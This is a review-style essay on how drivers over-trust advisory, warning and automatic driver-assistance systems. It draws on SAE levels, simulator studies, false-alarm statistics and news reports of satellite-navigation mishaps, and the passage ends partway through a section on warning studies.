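# Driver over-trust in advisory, warning and autonomous driver assistance, and how each can lead to accidents

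## How advice, warnings and automatic action divide the work of driving

Driver-assistance systems are electronics that help a person drive a car. Some show the speed limit or sound an alarm when the car drifts out of its lane. Others keep a set distance from the vehicle ahead, steer along the lane markings, or brake when a collision looks imminent. All of them depend on sensors and software that sometimes make errors, and how much harm an error does depends partly on the driver. A driver who sees the error can ignore it, but one who trusts the system may follow it into danger or may not be watching closely enough to notice the error.

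Japan's Advanced Safety Vehicle project, run jointly by industry, universities and government since 1991, adopted a guideline in the late 1990s that an assistance system should not make the driver overconfident. Inagaki (2011) describes the effect on design in *To What Extent May Assistance Systems Correct and Prevent ‘Erroneous’ Behaviour*. Japanese regulators feared that drivers would stop attending to traffic if the car performed every safety action by itself, so emergency braking was then designed to soften collisions rather than avoid them. If the fear was misplaced, this caution gave up some safety benefits, and some members of the project thought that older drivers in particular might miss out on them.

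### Who detects, who decides and who acts

Driving involves perceiving the road, understanding the situation, choosing an action and carrying it out. Assistance systems can give advice, issue warnings or act automatically, depending on whether they help with only the early steps or with all four.

In advisory mode the system gives information or a recommendation, and the driver decides and acts. Satellite navigation, speed-limit displays and reversing cameras work this way. The driver still has to spot any hazard, though the information may help.

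In warning mode, the system alerts the driver only when it detects danger. Examples include forward collision warning, lane departure warning and blind spot warning. The driver decides whether to believe the alert and must do any braking or steering.

In autonomous mode the system detects, decides and acts. Automatic emergency braking does this briefly, when a collision looks imminent and the driver has not responded adequately. Adaptive cruise control may do it for hours, holding a set speed and slowing to keep a distance from the vehicle ahead. Hands-free lane centring may also run for hours, steering continuously while the driver's hands are off the wheel. The word "autonomous" here means only that the action comes from the system, not that the car is driverless.

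In *System Limitation Experiences by Swedish Drivers Using ACC and LKA*, Klingegård and Larsson sort features under nearly the same headings (inform, warn and act). Their table shows that one job, such as helping drivers keep to the speed limit, can appear under all three. A dashboard display informs the driver of the limit, a warning alerts the driver who exceeds it, and the form of intelligent speed assistance listed under "act" holds the car's speed down.

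Lists for consumers tend to divide driver assistance features differently. Insurance Journal (2019) reported that AAA, Consumer Reports and two other American organisations had agreed on common names for these features and put collision intervention in a separate category from driving control assistance. The National Academies' *Evaluating and Delivering Advanced Driver Assistance Systems (ADAS) Education* (2025) makes a similar split. Both categories fall within autonomous mode, but the split is useful because a driver sees cruise control work every day and may never see automatic emergency braking work.

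A warning leaves the driver in charge, which fits the rule in the 1968 Convention on Road Traffic that drivers must have their vehicles under control in all circumstances. It also allows for machine error. But a warning does nothing for a driver who is distracted or has too little time, and Inagaki notes that a driver may also dismiss a correct warning for a reason that seems sensible but is mistaken. Automatic action covers those cases, but it gives authority to a machine that may itself misjudge the road situation.

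Designers can return some of that authority to drivers by letting them override the system. Inagaki calls this "soft protection", and calls a system that the driver cannot override "hard protection". He reports that drivers sometimes prefer soft protection, even though it may fail to stop their own mistakes. The choice matters just as much when the system makes the mistake, because the driver can correct it only if the system allows an override and the driver notices the problem in time.

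### How the modes relate to the SAE levels

The best-known classification of vehicle automation is set out in *J3016_202104 Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) from SAE International, an engineering body that publishes vehicle standards. It has six levels, from Level 0 (no driving automation) to Level 5 (full driving automation). Adaptive cruise control by itself is Level 1. Level 2, partial automation, combines continuous steering and speed control under the driver's constant supervision. From Level 3 upwards, the system performs the whole driving task while it is engaged.

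SAE's levels cover only sustained automation. They exclude warnings, because these automate none of the driving, and automatic emergency braking, because a momentary intervention does not change the driver's role. A chart in SAE Update (2022) therefore puts these features at Level 0. This can mislead newcomers, because a Level 0 feature can still take control of the car. Automatic emergency braking can stop the car without any input from the driver, yet it sits at a lower level than a cruise control that adjusts the speed by a few miles an hour.

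Shi and Gasser, of Germany's Federal Highway Research Institute, want to fill this gap with a broader scheme that treats informing and warning functions, sustained automation and temporary interventions as separate principles of operation. They propose levels for the temporary interventions too. This arrangement seems better for studying over-trust, since a system that acts for one second puts quite different demands on the driver from one that acts for an hour.

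SAE assigns a level to the feature in use at a given moment, so the same car can be at Level 2 on a motorway and Level 0 in town. The driver's duties continue at both levels. In SAE's example, someone who stops watching the road while adaptive cruise control is on is still the driver and is neglecting that role. A driver using hands-free lane centring still has to supervise it.

Most cars with any of these features have several. In an online survey of Swedish drivers in March 2021, Klingegård and Larsson found that 49% of the 1,002 respondents who used adaptive cruise control had five or more assistance systems, as did 83% of the 461 who used lane keeping assistance. The respondents answered a Facebook advertisement and were mostly men, so they may well be keener on technology than Swedish drivers in general. On one motorway trip, a car with several systems might recommend an exit, control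 its own speed and warn of a vehicle in the blind spot, while the emergency brake stays on standby.

A single feature can also switch from one mode to another within seconds. The emergency system that Inagaki describes tightens the seat belt and warns the driver as the car closes on the vehicle ahead, then brakes if the driver doesn't respond in time. He recommends more generally that systems help the driver to see, alert the driver if something still goes wrong, and act only if the alert fails or there is too little time for one.

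Drivers cannot always tell from a system's name how it operates. SAE's standard defines lane keeping assistance as a momentary intervention, while Klingegård and Larsson's survey describes it as a system that helps continuously while it is switched on. A driver who learned the term in one car could expect too much of the next one.

### Over-trust and over-reliance

Inagaki, a risk engineer at the University of Tsukuba, distinguishes over-trust from over-reliance, though people often use the terms as synonyms. Over-trust is the mistaken judgement that the system can be trusted in a situation it cannot handle. Over-reliance is the mistaken choice, based on that judgement, to leave a task to the system. A driver who believes that adaptive cruise control will stop for any obstacle over-trusts it. A driver who then looks down to read a message is also over-relying on it. A driver with the same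 false belief who keeps watching the road out of habit is in much less danger.

In *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, a paper on language models, Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) also treat trust as a state of mind and over-reliance as behaviour. They add that people also rely on a system to save time or effort, whatever they think of it. That complicates Inagaki's definition, in which over-reliance is always based on over-trust. A driver who knows that lane centring is fallible may pick up the phone anyway, and explaining the system's limits to that driver would not change much.

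Inagaki classifies over-trust by what the driver overrates, using three of the dimensions of trust that Lee and Moray distinguished in earlier work. The first is performance, or how well the system has worked. A driver who overrates it assumes that because the system has coped with everything so far, it will cope with whatever comes next. The second is process, or how the system works. Here the mistake is to use the system without reading the manual, on the assumption that the details do not matter. The third is purpose, or the intention behind the system. A driver who overrates it sees the car do something strange and supposes that there must be a good reason.

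Slides by Inagaki (2016) describe a car following another under adaptive cruise control when a third car seems about to cut in between them. The cruise control shows no sign of slowing, and the driver cannot tell whether it has detected the third car and will brake shortly, or has not detected it. A driver who trusts the system's purpose tends to assume that it will brake, but every second spent waiting to find out leaves less distance for braking.

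How often drivers can observe a system also affects over-trust. Adaptive cruise control works in ordinary traffic, so drivers see it succeed hundreds of times and form a mental picture of what it does. Even a good picture may be wrong in a situation that looks familiar but differs in some detail. Drivers get almost no such experience with emergency braking, and most of what they believe about it probably comes from a salesperson or an advertisement. Inagaki thinks trust is harder to form on that basis, though he grants that people sometimes trust things without evidence.

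According to Inagaki, whether over-trust turns into over-reliance depends on how much the driver benefits and how much time is left to intervene. Cruise control lets the driver stretch a leg or think about the route, and it usually leaves time to take over. Emergency braking lasts a few seconds, which is too short for the driver to do anything useful with the freed attention or, realistically, to notice and correct a failure. Inagaki concludes that drivers are unlikely to over-rely on emergency braking, because they would be risking their lives for no benefit.

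That conclusion comes from reasoning, not an experiment, and one step looks weak. Inagaki counts only the benefit available during the few seconds in which the system brakes. But a driver who believes that the car will catch any mistake can benefit much earlier, by glancing at a phone throughout the journey. The lack of time to intervene would then make over-reliance more dangerous without discouraging it. The argument is stronger as a comparison with continuous automation, which gives the driver more experience of success and more to gain from looking away. One would therefore expect over-reliance there first.

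### False alarms, misses and what drivers do about them

A warning or automatic system can fail by alerting the driver or acting when there is no hazard, which is a false alarm, or by not responding to a real hazard, which is a miss.

Lees and Lee (2007), in *The influence of distraction and driving context on driver response*, define unnecessary alarms as those that occur in situations "judged hazardous by the algorithm but not by the driver". For example, a collision warning may sound when a car ahead slows to turn off the road, although the driver has already seen that the car will be gone in time. The system has worked as designed. The driver did not need the alert but can tell what caused it, and may even learn something about how the system works. Lees and Lee reserve "false alarm" for alerts that seem random to the driver, such as those caused by sensor noise. They class alerts set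 off by roadside objects on a bend separately as nuisance alarms, although these are also false alarms in the broader sense.

Drivers can depend on a warning system in two ways. Joachim Meyer named them compliance and reliance, as Meyer, in *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings* (2004), sets out. Compliance means acting when the system gives an alert. Reliance means taking no precaution while it is silent. A driver who brakes at the sound of a collision warning complies with it. A driver who pulls out of a side road without looking, because no warning has sounded, relies on it. (This is a narrower meaning of "reliance" than the one in Inagaki's "over-reliance", which covers automatic action as well.)

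A sensible driver would base each response on a different probability. Compliance should depend on how likely a hazard is given that an alert has sounded. Researchers call this the positive predictive value, and Bayes' theorem gives it as

P(hazard | alert) = (hit rate × base rate) ÷ [hit rate × base rate + false alarm rate × (1 − base rate)]

where the base rate is how often hazards occur at all. Reliance should depend on the negative predictive value, which is the probability that there is no hazard given that the system is silent.

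Because hazards are rare, a warning system's alerts can be correct far less often than its silence. Suppose a system detects 99% of hazards and gives a false alert in 1% of safe situations, on roads where one situation in a thousand is hazardous. Only about 9% of its alerts are correct, while its silence is correct about 99.999% of the time. The driver has good reason to doubt the alerts, but rarely experiences a missed hazard that would teach them to distrust the silence.

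People may not keep their reliance on a system's silence separate from their response to its alerts. In *On the Relation Between Reliance and Compliance*, Wiczorek, Meyer and Guenzler (2012) asked 60 students to find the digit 3 in blurred grids of numbers. Before each picture, a red cue indicated that the digit was there or a green cue indicated that it was not, and the researchers varied how often each colour was right. The accuracy of the green cues did not affect how strongly students followed the red ones, but the accuracy of the red cues did affect whether students used the green ones. Students used the green cues when 95% of red cues were correct. When only 75% of red cues were correct, they gave the green cues no weight, although 90% of those were correct. False alarms may therefore make people less willing to rely on silence as well as less willing to respond to alerts. This finding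 should be applied to driving with caution, because half of the pictures contained the digit and a visible green cue differs from a quiet dashboard.

When the system is wrong, the driver can make two kinds of error. An error of commission means following wrong output, such as braking hard for a false alarm. An error of omission means failing to act because the system gave no prompt. Inagaki uses similar terms more broadly, for any wrong or missing action by the driver, whether or not the system contributed to it.

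### A hypothetical case: a 70 mph limit read as 30

Suppose a car is travelling at 70 mph on a motorway where the limit is 70, and its camera reads a sign as 30. Each version below has the same error and differs only in the mode.

If the car only displays the limit, the driver sees a "30" that fits neither the road nor the traffic. Most drivers would presumably ignore it. A driver who does not know the road, or who has just passed signs for roadworks, might believe the display and brake. That would be an error of commission, with a risk of being hit from behind. The driver could still check the mirror before braking.

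If the car sounds a chime, the driver gets the same wrong information and is also interrupted. The driver may naturally look down to find out why it sounded. At 70 mph, the car travels about 63 metres during a two-second glance away from the road. A startled driver may also ease off the accelerator or brake before working out what the chime means. If false chimes keep sounding, the driver may switch the chime off and lose the correct warnings too.

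If the car slows by itself, the error takes effect whether or not the driver believes it. At a moderate deceleration of 2 metres per second squared, the car would take about nine seconds to slow to 30 mph. If another car were following one second behind and neither driver reacted, the second car would hit the first after about 5.6 seconds, at a closing speed of around 25 mph. With a two-second gap, the collision would come after about 7.9 seconds, but at around 35 mph, because the first car would have lost more speed by then.

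An attentive driver would prevent this by pressing the accelerator. If they did so after a second and a half, the car would have lost about 7 mph and the gap behind would have shrunk by little more than two metres. The danger is a driver who has stopped supervising, or who feels the car slow down and assumes it has detected something. A following driver who is paying attention would normally brake as well, so the crash requires at least two people to fail. Harder braking or a shorter gap would give both drivers less time to react.

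The opposite error, reading a 30 mph sign as 70, causes the system to miss speeding. The display would show a limit that is far too high, the chime would stay silent at 50 mph, and speed assistance would let the car continue at that speed. A cruise control that took its set speed from the signs might even accelerate. A driver who had come to depend on any of these could drive through a village much too fast without any prompt to slow down.

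| Mode | Machine's error | Driver's response | Possible accident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advisory | Display shows 30 on a 70 mph road | Ignores it, or brakes to obey it | A following vehicle hits the slowing car |
| Warning | Chime sounds although the car is within the limit | Looks down, brakes in surprise, or later switches the chime off | The car hits a vehicle ahead during the glance, or speeds later without a warning |
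| Warning | Chime stays silent at 50 mph in a 30 mph zone | Takes the silence to mean that the speed is legal | The car reaches a crossing or a bend too fast |
| Autonomous | Car slows itself from 70 to 30 mph | Overrides it late, or assumes that it has a reason | A following vehicle hits the car |
| Autonomous | Car does not slow for a 30 mph limit | Waits for it to slow | The car hits a pedestrian or leaves the road on a bend |

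## Wrong advice: when drivers reject it and when they follow it

Drivers can compare advice with the road ahead, what they already know about the area, and their sense of how often the system has been right before. They will probably follow advice that fits all three. If something conflicts, they may slow down and read a sign, or reject the advice.

How well drivers can spot wrong advice depends on what they can see and what they already know. If the system misreads the speed limit on a motorway as 30 mph, the driver can see that it is wrong and will mostly just be irritated. But a driver told to leave the motorway because of a closure ten miles ahead cannot see far enough to check. On an unfamiliar road at night, even a very bad recommendation may look plausible, because the driver has little to go on except the system's past record, which is usually good.

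### Advice that drivers could see was wrong

Hasan, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons in Cooperation*, asked 16 young adults to follow speed advice in a driving simulator and interviewed them about it. The advice came from experimental software designed to smooth stop-and-go traffic. Each participant drove one of 40 cars on a single-lane ring road in clear weather. A red line on the speedometer marked the advised speed, with a green band extending about 2.5 mph either side. Each drive had 90 seconds without advice, then 200 seconds with it. Everyone tried nine versions of the software, which held each recommendation for five, seven or ten seconds before it could change.

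Slow advice annoyed participants when the road ahead was empty. They felt they were causing the congestion they were there to relieve, and one described the pressure of seeing a long line of cars behind. Erratic advice annoyed them too. One version kept jumping between about 15 or 20 mph and 50 or 60, and a participant wondered why it did not just show a speed in between. Another participant resented advice that changed as soon as they had reached the right speed, and said they would throw such a system out of the window. Participants rated how likely they were to use each version on a highway, from 1 (very unlikely) to 5. The five-second versions averaged 1.85 and the ten-second versions 2.81, both below the midpoint of 3.

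All 16 participants said that advice to drive too fast made them very uncomfortable, and they chose to ignore it.

Eight of the 16 said they would ignore some or all of the advice because they had lost trust in the system. Some had noticed inconsistencies within a single drive, and others found that the advice contradicted what they had learnt about driving. One would ignore only the unreasonably high speeds, or treat them as a hint to speed up a little, and keep using the lower ones. Another said that in a real car they would listen for two minutes and then ignore everything. Ignoring only the implausible advice seems a reasonable way to use a fallible system, but it depends on being able to tell which advice is implausible.

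The simulator made bad advice fairly easy to recognise. Participants could see the traffic around them, and within seconds a bad speed led to a growing gap or a car that was suddenly too close. The experiment therefore gives better evidence about reactions to visibly poor advice than about over-trust. Participants were also told to follow the advice unless it seemed unsafe. This may have led some of them to follow advice they would have ignored in everyday driving, but it also explicitly allowed them to reject dangerous advice.

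The interviews have other limits. The participants came from one university and had driven for five and a half years on average. They took part without pay, so they were probably keener on simulators than most people. A single researcher coded all the answers. The figure of eight out of 16 counts people who brought up ignoring the advice in an open-ended interview, so it is not an estimate of how many drivers would ignore it on a real road, where a mistake could injure someone.

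One participant said they would follow the advice a bit more if they were driving somewhere unfamiliar.

### Advice that drivers could not easily check

In September 2026 Google Maps showed part of the A9, the road from Perth to Thurso in Scotland, as closed when it was open. According to Clubic's *À cause d'un bug, Google Maps envoie de nombreux automobilistes*, which draws on the BBC's reporting, drivers left the A9 between Dunkeld and Pitlochry for the U163, a winding single-track road with no purpose-built passing places. They included people in motorhomes, the driver of a large coach and someone transporting a boat. Some drove at up to 65 km/h (about 40 mph). When two vehicles met and could not pass, everyone had to reverse.

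The congestion lasted from Friday to Monday. One resident needed about 45 minutes for a ten-minute drive to her parents' house, and people worried that an ambulance or fire engine would not get through. Transport Scotland, the national transport agency, told drivers that the A9 was open and that the alternative route was unsuitable. Google removed the false closures and blamed a technical problem, but did not say what had caused it. Users were still reporting traffic problems days later, according to *Google Maps Glitch Wreaks Havoc In Scotland* (deCourville, 2026). Neither account mentions a crash.

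The drivers' decision to leave the A9 seems reasonable. Navigation apps often report road closures correctly, and nobody at the junction could see whether the A9 was clear several miles further on. A coach driver who then continued along a single-track road had better evidence that something was wrong, but by then there may have been a queue behind and nowhere to turn round.

Even drivers who check on a reported closure may not question whether it was real. Večernji list's *Tisuće vozača skrenulo s autoceste zbog jedne pogreške* reports a similar false closure on Germany's A3 motorway near Wiesbaden. Several drivers phoned the police to ask whether the closure had ended, apparently without doubting that it had existed.

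Darkness hides much of the evidence that a route is wrong. On the evening of 14 February 2026, an Amazon delivery driver heading for Foulness Island in Essex followed a satellite navigation route onto the Broomway, a six-mile tidal path across mudflats. WSOC-TV's *Stuck in the mud* reports that it was dark and that the usual road entrance was closed for the night. CNN's *Amazon delivery van gets stuck after following GPS onto ‘dangerous’ mudflats* reports that the correct route passes through a barrier by a security office. A stranger might well take that barrier for the end of the public road.

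The Independent's *Amazon delivery driver follows sat nav onto ‘deadliest footpath in Britain’* quotes a warning sign at the site that describes the path as very hazardous to vehicles and pedestrians. The reports do not establish whether the driver missed the sign in the dark or read it and trusted the route anyway. With the tide coming in, the driver abandoned the van and walked back to shore unhurt. A local farmer said that drivers go down the track until it becomes impassable and then get stuck trying to turn round, so they reject the advice too late to avoid trouble.

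### What 158 news reports show

The largest collection of such cases is in *Understanding “Death by GPS”* (2017), by Lin, Kuehl and colleagues. They contacted police departments in Minneapolis and Aachen and two American federal agencies, and found that no official dataset existed. So they used news stories, as public health researchers sometimes do to study rare events that nobody records centrally.

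They searched the LexisNexis news database for English-language stories published from 2010 onwards, refining their keywords as they went. About 41% of the results were relevant, which gave them 408 articles. Two researchers read these, removed opinion columns and duplicate accounts, and kept 158 stories, each about a different incident.

Two coders with training in both geography and computer science then classified each incident by type, seriousness, cause and several other features. They drew up the categories from ten articles and both coded the same 40 articles to check their agreement. Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement that corrects for chance and equals 1 when coders agree perfectly, was between 0.69 and 0.95 for every feature, and 0.79 for the technological cause. This was high enough for them to code the remaining articles separately.

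| What happened | Incidents | Share of all 158 |
|---|---|---|
| Single-vehicle crash | 51 | 32% |
| Crash with another vehicle | 26 | 17% |
| Crash with a pedestrian or cyclist | 13 | 8% |
| Vehicle stranded or stuck | 31 | 20% |
| Long detour, for example to the wrong address | 25 | 16% |
| Driving on the wrong side of the road | 7 | 4% |
| Trespass | 5 | 3% |

The incidents killed 52 people. Single-vehicle collisions made up 57% of the crashes, compared with 15% in a representative sample of crashes reported to American police. Collisions with buildings, walls, guardrails and overhead bridges made up 42%, compared with less than 2% in the police sample. This fits the idea that many drivers had followed a route that did not suit their vehicle. Some of the difference may arise because journalists are more likely to write about a lorry stuck under a bridge than about an ordinary rear-end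 collision.

The coders could identify a technological cause in about 120 incidents. In 64 of these, the map's information about the road was missing or wrong. Missing or wrong clearance heights contributed to 17 incidents, and missing or wrong physical road characteristics, such as width or surface, contributed to 30. Lin and colleagues report the share for physical road characteristics as "over 24%", which is right for incidents with a known cause, but the share of all 158 incidents is 19%.

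These errors are difficult to catch early because a lane may be wide enough at the junction but too narrow half a mile later, or a low bridge may be round a bend. A driver might also assume that the route takes account of the vehicle's height when the software has no information about it. Inagaki attributes this kind of over-trust to not knowing how a system works.

Unfamiliarity with the area also seems to matter. The coders could tell whether the people involved were local in 63% of incidents, and 78% of those incidents involved non-locals. This does not show that non-locals run a higher risk on each trip, because people also use navigation more when they are away from home. One driver's explanation for ending up in a swamp suggests how unfamiliarity can contribute: "I don't know the area at all, so I just thought it was okay."

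Researchers cannot calculate the rate of serious incidents per trip with navigation from these news stories, because the stories cover an unknown fraction of the incidents and give no information about the number of trips. Newspapers tend to overreport deaths and unusual events, but a driver who dies without a witness may leave no sign that navigation played any part. Five English-speaking countries produced 97% of the articles. The stories also cannot show how many of these drivers would have got lost or crashed with a paper map, or how many other people navigation has kept from doing so.

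Even the proportions depend on how researchers search. The Swiss National Science Foundation's *Preventing GPS-caused traffic chaos* describes a later collection by Schade, Savino and Schöning, who looked for stories about navigation systems causing chaos and problems. They found 90 incidents between 2010 and 2023. Traffic jams made up half of the disruptions, and accidents only a third of the safety hazards. Lin and colleagues had looked for catastrophes, so it is unsurprising that they found more crashes.

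### Four paths from advice to an accident

Following a wrong route usually just wastes time, but it can be fatal if the road is unsuitable for the vehicle. ETV Bharat (2026), an Indian news outlet, reports in Kannada on a crash in Bengaluru at about 1.25 a.m. on 27 March. According to the police, a truck driver carrying a heavy load of metal rods did not know the way and followed Google Maps onto a narrow, sloping road where heavy vehicles were prohibited. He lost control on the slope and hit a parked cab from behind, pushing it about 100 metres into a wall. The cab, which ran on compressed natural gas, caught fire with its driver inside, and he died. The police had opened a negligence case against the truck driver and were still investigating, so speed, brakes or the load may also have contributed.

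A driver can also crash by making a sudden manoeuvre to obey an instruction. Suppose a navigation voice says "turn left" 50 metres before a side road, and the car is travelling at 50 mph. To slow to 15 mph for the turn, the driver would need to brake at about 4.5 metres per second squared, which is hard braking. If the driver takes one second to react, the figure rises to about 8.2, close to the limit of ordinary tyres on a dry road. The driver behind has no reason to expect such sudden braking. Missing the turn would be much safer and would normally add only a few minutes to the journey.

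Instructions can be too simple for a junction even when they come in time. Lin and colleagues link 18 incidents to problems with spoken or visual guidance. In one, a driver at a roundabout at night followed an instruction to take the first left. The instruction meant the first legal left, but she took the very first, which was a freeway exit ramp. She entered the freeway in the wrong direction and died. In another, a driver turned right onto a railway line beside the slip road he wanted. He drove along it for about ten kilometres and jumped out before a train destroyed his car.

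Looking at the screen might not have helped him. Satellite positioning is slightly inaccurate, so navigation software often "snaps" the car's position to the nearest road on the map. Lin and colleagues think this probably contributed to three incidents in which people drove along railway tracks, and to a few in which they drove on the wrong side of a divided road. A driver who had doubts and checked the map would have seen the car shown where it should have been.

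Watching the screen instead of the road is dangerous even when the advice is correct. Lin and colleagues found that incidents involving distraction tended to be more serious, and that 21 deadly incidents involved it. In five of those, drivers were using features they did not need at the time, and one of these drivers killed a cyclist while zooming in on the map. The link between distraction and severity may be partly an artefact, since police and reporters probably look harder for distraction after a death.

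Poor advice can make the distraction worse. Nine of the 16 participants in the experiment by Hasan and colleagues sometimes found the advice on the speedometer distracting. Three of those nine considered the distraction a major problem only when the advice added to their mental load. One participant said they paid less attention to what was ahead because they were concentrating on staying inside the green band.

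Thai PBS World reports a less serious example from Samut Sakhon, Thailand. An 83-year-old woman in an unfamiliar area was distracted by her navigation, missed the signs and drove her car up a narrow U-turn bridge for motorcycles. The car was damaged, but nobody was reported hurt. A local vendor said it was the fourth car to do this, so the signs or the bridge's appearance probably contributed.

It is hardest to document cases where bad advice leads a driver to ignore good advice later. Hasan and colleagues saw distrust carry over in the simulator. Participants expected each new version of the software to behave like the earlier ones, and one deliberately disregarded an advised speed, expecting it to change again soon. False closures can recur on real roads. The Courier describes another case in which Google Maps showed the A9 as closed when it was open, this time during roadworks between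 Perth and Luncarty. A local driver who has seen this happen twice might reasonably stay on the A9 the next time Google Maps shows it as closed, even if there really is a crash or a flood ahead.

No accident of this kind appears among the 2026 cases, but a news search would be unlikely to find one. If a driver ignored a correct closure warning and ran into stationary traffic, journalists would probably report that the driver was going too fast. A detailed interview would be needed to learn that the driver had stopped believing the app months earlier.

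### Is advice the safest mode?

Advisory assistance is arguably the safest kind because wrong advice has no effect until the driver acts on it. In the experiment by Hasan and colleagues, all 16 participants refused to follow advised speeds that felt too fast, which supports this argument for errors that drivers can see. If the same software had controlled the accelerator, they would have had to notice the error and override it before the car got too close to the one in front. Drivers usually have even more time to reject wrong route advice, often several minutes.

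The argument is weaker when the driver keeps the decision but lacks the information to make it well. Lin and colleagues describe a Canadian couple who chose the "shortest" route offered by their device through rural Nevada. The device did not indicate that this route included a road that received little maintenance. They were stranded for 49 days, and the husband died.

Richard Hawkins, a safety researcher, warns in the University of York's *Driver assist* that people who see an advisory system work well may stop treating it as advisory and start to rely on it. This is a general concern, and he gives no measurements, but it is plausible for navigation. Someone who has followed thousands of correct instructions is unlikely to consider each new one separately, so in practice the system chooses the route.

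Wrong advice can also affect people who never receive it. The cab driver in Bengaluru was waiting in a parked car, and the residents along the U163 were at home. The truck driver was free to reject the route, but that could protect the cab driver only if the truck driver did reject it. Because one map error can reach everyone using the app, many drivers may each make the same reasonable choice and together block a road that none would have blocked alone.

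We cannot tell from these cases whether advice is safer or more dangerous overall than warnings or automatic action without rates for each mode. Advice seems to be the most forgiving mode when the driver can see the error and has time to respond. Much of that advantage disappears in the dark on an unfamiliar road, or when the driver is looking at the screen.

Better information could give drivers something to compare the advice with. Lin and colleagues recommend that routing software account for the type of vehicle and the weather, and that devices warn users when a route may cross unsafe terrain. Schade and colleagues would show drivers more about each suggested route and let them choose. Drivers would need to read these details before setting off, since reading them while driving would add to the time they spend looking at the screen.

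## False and unnecessary warnings: irritation, slower responses and switched-off systems

A collision warning may leave a driver only a second or two to brake, whereas a route instruction often allows several seconds for thought. That is rarely enough time to check the collision warning properly, so the driver's response depends heavily on how often earlier warnings were right. A driver who has heard many false warnings may react slowly to the next one, or may already have switched the system off.

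### Why an accurate system can give mostly false alarms

*Alarm Effectiveness in Driver-centered Collision-Warning Systems* (Parasuraman, Hancock and Olofinboba, 1997) applied Bayes' rule to collision warnings and showed that most alerts can be false even when the system is sensitive and has a low false alarm rate, because collisions are rare. If one approach in 1,000 is dangerous, and the system has a 99% detection rate and a 1% false alarm rate, a driver would hear 99 true alerts and 999 false ones in 100,000 approaches, so only about 9% of the alerts would be true.

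Cutting the false alarm rate to 0.1% raises the share of true alerts to only about 50%. For 90% of alerts to be true, the system could give a false alert in no more than about one in 9,000 safe approaches. Better detection would barely help, since detecting every real danger would add only one true alert to the 99.

Figures from real roads suggest that one in 1,000 may be too high. Smith and Zhang (2004), in *SAfety VEhicles using adaptive Interface Technology (Task 9)*, a review for an American government programme, cite an estimate that a driver has a rear-end collision about once in 25 years. In an American field test of forward collision warning, the first 15 drivers received about 1.5 alerts an hour. At that rate, someone who drives for an hour a day would receive nearly 14,000 alerts in 25 years. Near misses deserve an alert too, but Smith and Zhang still expected nuisance alerts to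 outnumber appropriate ones by several orders of magnitude.

The final figures from the same test, which Lees and Lee cite, were better. The 66 drivers received about one alert per 100 miles, and slightly under half were false. Many of the others were probably unnecessary, since the drivers are unlikely to have come close to crashing every 200 miles.

Unnecessary alarms can come from the system's rule for danger even when its sensors work perfectly. Abe, Itoh and Tanaka (2002), in *Dynamics of Drivers' Trust in Warning Systems*, used a rule that compares the distances two cars would need to stop:

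warning distance = V₁ × RT + V₁² ÷ 2D₁ − V₂² ÷ 2D₂

Here V₁ and V₂ are the speeds of the following and leading cars, D₁ and D₂ are their assumed decelerations, and RT is the following driver's assumed reaction time. The alert sounds when the gap is shorter than the warning distance. Abe and colleagues assumed a one-second reaction time and a deceleration of 5.88 metres per second squared for both cars. With those settings, a driver following at a steady 80 km/h gets an alert at a gap of 22 metres. The formula does not account for where the leading car is going, so the driver still gets an alert, at 54 metres, if that car has slowed to 40 km/h to turn off.

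### Random alarms and alarms with a visible cause

Lees and Lee tested whether being able to see what set off an alarm matters to drivers. Sixty-four people aged 20 to 35 drove a simulator for 27 minutes on an urban road with a 35 mph limit. They all met the same 17 events. Twelve needed no response, such as a parked car straightening up or a vehicle ahead slowing gently to turn right. In four others, a similar situation became dangerous, and in the last, a parked car suddenly pulled out.

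There were four groups of 16. One had no warning system, and one had an accurate system that sounded only for the five dangerous events. The unnecessary-alarm group also heard an alarm at each of the 12 harmless events. The false-alarm group instead heard the 12 extra alarms 100 metres before or after the harmless events, so that they seemed random. In both of these groups, only 5 of the 17 alarms (29%) were for dangerous events. Half of each group also had to search a list on a touchscreen for phrases that partly matched "discover project missions", and earned ten cents for each correct answer.

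| Warning system | Mean trust (1 to 5) | Response to the 12 extra alarms | Behaviour in the four dangerous events |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 3.3 | No extra alarms | Slowed more than drivers with no system |
| With unnecessary alarms | 3.8 | Braked 82% of the time, losing about 7.5 mph | Braked most often |
| With false alarms | 2.5 | Braked 35% of the time, losing about 0.5 mph | Slowed less and swerved more |

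The two imperfect systems were wrong equally often, but drivers trusted the one with unnecessary alarms about as much as they trusted the accurate system. This supports Lees and Lee's view that drivers can learn from an alarm with a visible cause. Drivers who had heard random alarms tended not to comply with the true ones. They slowed only a little and then had to swerve, and swerving on a busy road could take a car into the next lane.

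Even the system with false alarms gave distracted drivers some benefit. They lifted off the accelerator sooner in the four dangerous events than distracted drivers with no system. When the parked car pulled out at the end, the type of system made no significant difference. Collisions were rare and spread fairly evenly across the groups, so the experiment shows worse responses after false alarms but not more crashes.

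The drivers heard an extra alarm roughly every two minutes, far more often than in the field test. Half an hour is also too short for drivers to tire of an alarm with an obvious cause, and Lees and Lee accept that drivers may come to find unnecessary alarms annoying. The study could detect only large effects of distraction on how drivers responded to each system. The false alarms always came near an event, so they were not quite random and may have seemed less arbitrary.

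### Slower braking, and braking for nothing

Distrust can continue after the fault that caused it has gone. Abe and colleagues asked eight employees of the Japan Automobile Research Institute to follow a car at 80 km/h in 15 simulator trials of about three minutes each. The car ahead braked sharply once in every trial, at an unpredictable moment. The warning system worked correctly for the first six trials, gave false alarms in the next three, and worked correctly again for the last six.

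During the three faulty trials, drivers took longer to brake after a warning and rated their trust in the system lower. Neither measure returned to its original level in the last six trials, although every warning was correct again. The study had only eight drivers. It also had no comparison group that drove 15 faultless trials, so fatigue may explain some of the slower braking, though it is a less obvious explanation for the lower trust.

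However, drivers do not simply learn to ignore an unreliable system. In *Effects of Single versus Multiple Warnings on Driver Performance* (Cummings, Kilgore and colleagues, 2007), 40 people drove a simulator while doing small sums on a display inside the car. Each person made two drives with 32 alarms, spaced about 30 to 45 seconds apart. Three-quarters of the alarms were true in one drive and a quarter in the other.

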